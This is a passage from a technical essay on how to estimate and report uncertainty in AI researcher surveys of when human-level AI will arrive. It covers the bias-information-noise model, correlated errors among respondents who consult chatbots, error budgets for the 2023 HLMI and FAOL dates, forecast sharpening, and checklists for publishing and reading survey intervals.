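Resolved yes-or-no questions allow a more detailed split of forecasting error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains its "BIN" model with a game in which forecasters predict whether two coin tosses will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is information, and it is useful because it follows the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also switches between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

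In the model, an event happens if a hidden score Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of the evidence, Z, on the same scale. With the variance of Z* set to 1, the definitions are:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information, γ = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise, δ = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The model turns the reading, Z, into a stated probability, Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It assumes that the hidden variables are normally distributed, that members of a group have the same expected bias, information and noise, and that events are independent. It also assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and the data could not separate bias, information and noise.

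Satopää and colleagues applied it to a forecasting tournament on world politics that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Removing all noise would have cut a typical group's Brier score by roughly half, and bias and missing information were each responsible for about a quarter. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. It leaves most of the bias and missing information in place, so both belong to the shared error of an AI survey.

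The model also has a parameter, c, for the covariance between two group members' readings. It is tempting to treat this as a measure of shared error, but as Satopää and colleagues note, two people's readings can move together because they share good information or because they share a misconception. The correlation between their errors follows from the definitions:

correlation of Z − Z* between two people = (1 + c − 2γ) / (1 + δ − γ)

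In one simulation, Satopää and colleagues chose values meant to resemble untrained forecasters: γ = 0.2, δ = 1 and c = 0.05. The formula then gives an error correlation of 0.65/1.8, or 0.36. Two people whose readings hardly agree can have errors this correlated because both lack most of the information that decides the outcome. On this scale, the average of a crowd of any size would be less accurate than the average of three independent forecasters, even before counting bias.

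An analyst could apply the model to ESPAI answers by comparing each respondent's probability that a task would be feasible by a fixed date with whether it was feasible by then. Bias would mean expecting too much or too little progress overall. But it would be hard to get enough independent events. Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison, on subjects from bond yields to Ebola, and the average correlation between forecasts of different events was only 0.12. They warn that no single remedy fits every case and that the independence assumption can fail badly when events come from one underlying process, as in macroeconomic forecasting, and AI milestones clearly do.

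### Errors shared through language models

Respondents can now ask a chatbot for a forecast before answering a survey, which could create a new source of shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

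Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but comparing the models with them is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same measure of error. Spiro defines error as the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), which makes some correlation unavoidable. Three forecasters who knew nothing and always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because they would all be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it did not. Still, the models had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

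*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result with a design closer to the variance split above. In it, 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for each question. But the average errors of different models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging repeated answers from one model therefore removes the scatter, but adding other models removes little of the remaining error.

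The effect on a survey depends on how many respondents rely on chatbots. Suppose ρ, the correlation between two respondents' errors, is 0.77 if both copy a model's answer and 0.05 otherwise. If 10% of respondents copy, only 1% of pairs consist of two copiers, so the average ρ rises to just 0.057. If 30% copy, it rises to about 0.115, and a sample of any size is then equivalent to at most about nine independent respondents, down from 20.

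Such copying may not yet be common in expert surveys. Spiro checked whether Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers after the release of ChatGPT, using 179 questions that were open at the time. Once he allowed for movement towards the correct outcome, he found no significant effect (p = 0.36), but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. He compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when people had been using ChatGPT for only two months. The result is therefore weak evidence of how respondents behave in 2026.

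### How few independent observations there are

Thousands of answers make σ easy to estimate, but each task provides at most one observation for estimating τ², however many people forecast it. In the invented example, if the six tasks are independent and their shared errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.07 to 0.47. The upper limit on the effective sample size could then be anywhere from two to 15 independent respondents.

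Even that range is too narrow if the tasks depend on the same technology. If the six tasks test only two separate advances, they provide only two observations. The interval for ρ then runs from about 0.04 to 0.88, so the limit could be anywhere from one respondent to 23. Recruiting ten times as many people for each task would barely change this range.

Asking about the same tasks in several waves adds less information about ρ than the number of waves suggests. Even if the respondents differ, every wave's forecast for the Putnam competition is scored against the same outcome. If a surprising advance makes the 2016 forecast too late, it will probably make the 2022 forecast too late as well. Treating these forecasts as independent tests would make the interval for ρ too narrow.

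The revisions have the same weakness. The 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023 accounts for 87% of the sum of squared revisions for HLMI, so the estimate depends largely on the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Without that revision, the typical size would be less than four years instead of eight. Even if the three revisions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their typical size would be about 5 to 30 years.

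It is also unclear whether errors on short-range tasks carry over to HLMI. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues compared 266 respondents' HLMI dates with their dates for individual milestones and found no significant relation (p = 0.70). If respondents think about milestones and HLMI separately, τ² for poker or essay writing may be a poor estimate of τ² for HLMI.

More frequent surveys of the same people, such as LEAP's, will provide many more revisions and distinguish changes of mind from changes in who was surveyed. But dozens of monthly revisions within a few years would still mostly record how one group reacted to the same period of progress in language models. Estimating how far off such a group's forecasts typically are also requires periods in which AI developed differently, which more frequent surveys can't provide.

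## Building and reporting a wider interval

Before calculating a wider range for the HLMI date, an analyst has to decide what the range should describe. It could describe the average opinion of AI researchers, the 50% year that the survey might have produced if it had used other reasonable wording or had been run in another year, or the year HLMI arrives. Each needs a different calculation, and for the 2023 survey the results differ greatly.

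| What the range describes | Errors it has to include | Result for HLMI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion of people like the respondents | Sampling | 95% range, 2045 to 2049 at its widest |
| 50% year under other wordings and in other years | Sampling, question format, revisions | Illustrative 95% range, 2031 to 2095 |
| Arrival of HLMI | All of these, plus doubt about future events | 60% range, 2031 to 2110, from the published curve |

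The ranges in the last two rows are similar by coincidence. The range from 2031 to 2095 is for the 50% year, while the range from 2031 to 2110 is for the year HLMI arrives. Even if the aggregate forecast were perfectly calibrated, HLMI would have a 40% chance of arriving outside the second range.

### The average opinion of researchers

The sampling interval is the right one for a reader who wants to know what researchers think. The analyst should bootstrap the 50% year as well as the curve, by reading the year off each resampled curve and reporting the range of the middle 95% of those years.

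This interval covers only people like those who replied. To describe everyone invited, the analyst also has to allow for non-response. Suppose the average probability among non-respondents typically differs from the respondents' average by five percentage points in either direction. Non-respondents were 85% of those invited, so this adds a standard error of 4.25 points. Combined with a realistic sampling error of 0.7 points, it raises the 95% margin from 1.4 points to 8.4, and the range for the 50% year becomes roughly 2041 to 2057. The five points are a guess, but leaving out non-response assumes that the two groups' averages are the same.

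### The 50% year under other wordings and in other years

In 2023 the aggregate forecast put HLMI 24 years away. It makes sense to measure errors in that wait as ratios, because forecast waits seem to change in proportion to their length. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, while the 10% year for HLMI moved only two years earlier. Counted from 2023, each wait shrank by about a third.

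An error budget lists each source of error with its standard deviation on the log scale. If the errors are independent, their variances add.

| Source of error | Calculation | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Largest possible margin, about 2.4 years: 2.4 / (1.96 × 24) | 0.05 | 1% |
| Question format | Half the log of the ratio between formats: ½ ln(34/17) | 0.35 | 39% |
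| One year's revision | ln(37/24) | 0.43 | 60% |
| Combined | √(0.05² + 0.35² + 0.43²) | 0.56 | 100% |

The 95% range is then

24 × e^(±1.96 × 0.56) ≈ 8 to 72 years

or 2031 to 2095. It runs from a third of the published wait to three times that wait. Surveying an unlimited number of researchers would shorten this 64-year range by only about four months.

This example illustrates the method. Nobody has tested how often such ranges contain the right answer, and the result depends on several assumptions.

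The figure for question format is half the log gap between the two formats, which is the standard error of their average if they are random picks from a larger set of reasonable formats. But two formats may not show how much wording can matter. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Very small probabilities are probably more sensitive to wording than dates are, but the example is a good reason not to treat 0.35 as an upper limit.

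Better evidence on which format is more accurate would narrow the range. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance on this in the forecasting literature, and Zhang and colleagues called for research to settle it. If one format proved more accurate, an analyst could drop the other. The range would then be about 2030 to 2063 using answers in years, or about 2037 to 2103 using answers in probabilities.

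The figure for revisions comes from a single unusual year. The typical size of all three revisions since 2016 is 0.29 on this scale, which gives a range of 2033 to 2081. Allowing for two years of revisions as large as the one in 2023 gives 2029 to 2119.

The budget may also count some sampling error twice, since each revision already contains the sampling error of both waves, but this makes little difference here. Correlation between the errors would be a bigger problem. If the people with no firm view of HLMI were both the most sensitive to format and the quickest to follow the news, those two errors might be correlated, and adding them as if they were independent would make the range too narrow. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add directly to 0.83, for a range of 2028 to 2145.

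Finally, the "95%" is only nominal. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the analyst knows the standard deviations, but the one for the format effect in the budget comes from a single gap between two formats. The standard correction for so little data raises the multiplier to 12.7. With that multiplier, the format effect alone would give a range from about four months to nearly 2,000 years. That range is too wide to be useful, but it shows how much the narrower one depends on judgement.

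Sources of error missing from the budget would matter less. Adding 0.1 for non-response and another 0.1 for the underrepresentation of frontier-company researchers would widen the range by about three years.

### Adding the FAOL answers

The largest omission is the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations. The range of 2031 to 2095 for HLMI does not contain 2116, the same survey's 50% year for FAOL. A range calculated the same way for FAOL, from a third of the wait to three times the wait, would run from 2054 to 2302 and would not contain the HLMI date of 2047. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, so neither range should exclude the other's central estimate.

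Adamczewski argues that consistency supports combining the HLMI and FAOL questions. The survey team already merges answers in years with answers in probabilities, although the two differ greatly, so a large difference between HLMI and FAOL is not in itself a reason to keep them separate. He also notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on the question.

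To include FAOL in the budget, the analyst can centre the range between the two waits on the log scale:

√(24 × 93) ≈ 47 years

The new centre is 2070, close to the 2073 that Adamczewski got by pooling the individual answers. Half the log gap between the questions is ½ ln(93/24), or 0.68. Combining it with the earlier errors gives a standard deviation of 0.88 and a range from 2031 to the late 2280s. The early end hardly changes, because the later centre offsets the greater width.

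The late end of the interval deserves little confidence. The calculation assumes that question format affects forecasts of FAOL as much as forecasts of HLMI, but the effect on FAOL is probably larger. Respondents asked how many years away a 50% chance of FAOL was gave a median of 70, while those asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years gave a median of 10%. The calculation also uses a normal distribution on a log scale, which puts the most weight near 2070, a date that neither question format produced.

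Publishing the HLMI range and the pooled range together would therefore be better. The first shows how the forecast might have changed if AI Impacts had asked about HLMI differently, and the second allows for doubt about whether HLMI was the right question. Keeping the centre at 2047 and adding the FAOL gap in both directions would be a mistake, because the FAOL answers give no reason to expect an earlier date.

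### The arrival of HLMI

A range for the date of the event itself also has to allow for surprises that no choice of question wording could reveal. The best way to estimate its width would be to measure how far off similar forecasts have been.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, uses past forecast errors to judge how uncertain the economic outlook is. It publishes its participants' individual projections in summary form, but these summaries alone are not enough to gauge the full range of possible outcomes (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2007, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors*). Participants therefore also say how the uncertainty they see today compares with the past average. The benchmark is the average root mean squared error of various private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years (Reifschneider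 and Tulip, 2017, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*).

To calculate a root mean squared error, an analyst subtracts each past forecast from the actual outcome, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Forecasts for one year ahead and three years ahead need separate calculations, because errors are usually larger for forecasts further ahead. If the errors are roughly normally distributed and average close to zero, a range extending one root mean squared error on each side of the forecast should contain the outcome about 68% of the time.

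This method captures shared error automatically, because a past miss is the distance between a forecast and the truth and so includes any error the forecasters had in common. The method assumes that the future will be about as hard to predict as the past, so the participants' own comments are a useful addition.

AI forecasting has no comparable record. Twenty years of one-year forecasts provide 20 misses from separate periods, but collecting 20 such misses from 24-year forecasts would take 480 years. HLMI also happens only once, so the record would have to come from other milestones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration as one reason they consider the field's forecasting infrastructure immature.

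The two tasks that Zhang and colleagues counted as achieved are too few to give a reliable interval. The 2016 averages had log errors of 0.18 for poker and 0.85 for Atari games, which have a root mean square of 0.61. Applying this to the 2023 HLMI forecast gives a 95% range of 7 to 80 years, or 2030 to 2103. This is close to the range from the error budget, but even if the two errors were independent and normal, the true root mean square could be anywhere from half to six times 0.61, which would put the late end of the range between 45 years and more than 40,000 years away.

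A longer record of short-range forecasts would increase the sample size, but those forecasts would still cover shorter periods than AI timelines do. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people with short and long timelines scored about equally well on one-year questions.

Until a better record exists, the analyst can start from the aggregate forecast's spread over arrival years and add uncertainty about the curve's position. Near its centre, the 2023 curve has a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the log scale. Adding the budget's 0.56 raises this to only about 1.5, because the variances add and the curve is already wide. The 60% range grows from 2031–2110 to about 2030–2117. This slightly overstates the change, because the curve already mixes both question formats.

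### Sharpening the average curve

Some also argue that an average of many forecasts is too spread out and that analysts should narrow it, which is called sharpening. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, A and B, each with a variance of 1. One expert knows only A, and the other knows only B. Each gives a forecast centred on the known part with a variance of 1, which is exactly right given what that expert knows.

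Averaging the two probability distributions gives a forecast centred on (A + B)/2. Its variance is 1.5 on average, made up of 1 for the experts' own uncertainty and 0.5 for their disagreement. But the outcome is A + B, so the centre misses by (A + B)/2, which has a variance of only 0.5. The average is therefore √3, or about 1.7, times too wide, although both experts were perfectly calibrated. (Someone who could combine their knowledge properly would know the answer exactly.)

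*Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) discusses how this kind of averaging affects calibration and demonstrates the effect with data from experts in a large risk study. Ranjan and Gneiting later gave the proof that the LEAP team cites.

The example follows from a general rule. Let V be the average variance that the experts state and D the variance of their central forecasts. The pooled forecast has a variance of V + D, and the squared error of its centre equals the experts' average squared error minus D. If the experts are calibrated, their average squared error should be V, so the pooled forecast's expected squared error is only V − D, which is less than its variance of V + D.

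An analyst can sometimes reject the assumption that experts are calibrated before the outcomes are known. Across LEAP's questions, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them made up 51%. If the experts were calibrated, the expected squared error of the pooled centre would be slightly negative, which is impossible. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the experts' own ranges are too narrow on average. The difference between the shares is small and depends on the fitted curves, but it suggests that some of the extra width from pooling is useful.

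With enough resolved questions, the analyst can choose between the two corrections by comparing the squared errors of pooled forecasts with V + D. If the squared errors are usually larger, the analyst should widen the curve, and if they are usually smaller, sharpen it. Sharpening is most promising when experts have different pieces of good information, as in the example. Widening is more appropriate when they rely on the same evidence and underestimate how wrong it could be.

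A common way to sharpen a probability p is to raise its odds to a power a greater than 1:

sharpened odds = (p / (1 − p))^a

With a = 2, a 30% chance becomes about 16%, a 70% chance becomes about 84%, and 50% stays the same. Sharpening therefore leaves the 50% year at 2047, however large a is, and cannot correct an error in that year.

Both corrections can be right at once, because sharpening changes the spread of the curve around the 50% year, while the error budget accounts for uncertainty about the 50% year itself. The table shows them applied to the 2023 HLMI forecast, with values interpolated between its published points.

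| Version of the curve | 20% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2031 | 2110 |
| Widened for doubt about the 50% year | 2030 | 2117 |
| Sharpened with a = 2 | 2036 | 2072 |
| Sharpened, then widened | 2034 | 2079 |

The exponent of 2 is arbitrary, and AI surveys have too few resolved questions to estimate a better one. Respondents also share much of their evidence, and since 2022 AI results have more often surprised forecasters than shown their ranges to be too cautious. The case for sharpening the HLMI curve is therefore currently weak.

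The choice of correction matters little to someone preparing for an early arrival, since the 20% year stays between 2030 and 2036 in every version. But it could change the answer by decades for a decision that depends on the 80% year, such as how long to fund a pension scheme that assumes human labour. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of optimising around one date.

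### Before publishing an interval

- Name the target in the caption. "95% sampling interval for the average forecast of authors at six venues" is much harder to misread than "95% confidence interval".
- Print the ends of the interval in years, so that readers do not have to measure them from a chart.
- Report each question format separately beside the combined result, and put HLMI and FAOL in the same table.
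- Show the error budget, including the guesses. For each source of error, give the size, the evidence behind it and the reason for leaving it out if you did.
- Repeat the calculation with the errors added directly instead of in quadrature. If the conclusion changes, say so next to the main result.
- Give the date when people answered. If publication comes more than a year later, as it did for the 2024 wave, include an allowance for revisions.
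- Describe arrival with two points on the curve, as Adamczewski recommends, and round them. He says that turning his 2048 and 2103 into 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.
- Release the anonymised individual answers, and decide in advance how to judge whether AI has achieved each milestone. Without both, nobody can estimate the shared error later.

### Before relying on a published interval

- Find out what the analysts varied to produce it. If they only redrew the respondents, it is a sampling interval, whatever the caption calls it.
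- Divide 98 by the square root of the number of respondents. This is the largest 95% sampling margin, in percentage points, that an equally weighted average probability can have. A published margin below that figure may contain no allowance for any other error.
- Compare the interval with the gap between question formats. If the gap is much larger, as it was for HLMI in 2023, the interval probably leaves out the effect of wording.
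- Look up the previous wave. The 2022 date of 2060 is far outside the 2023 sampling interval, so a reader in 2022 who had treated a similar interval as the limit of possible change would soon have been wrong.
- If the authors report good coverage on past questions, count how many separate technical advances those questions tested, and check whether they included forecasts that had not yet come true.
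- If the authors sharpened the forecast, ask which resolved questions they used to choose the amount. A power chosen because the resulting curve looked sensible is a personal judgement.
- Check whether the interval covers the average forecast, the 50% year or the event before comparing it with an interval from another survey. A narrower one may simply describe something easier to estimate.
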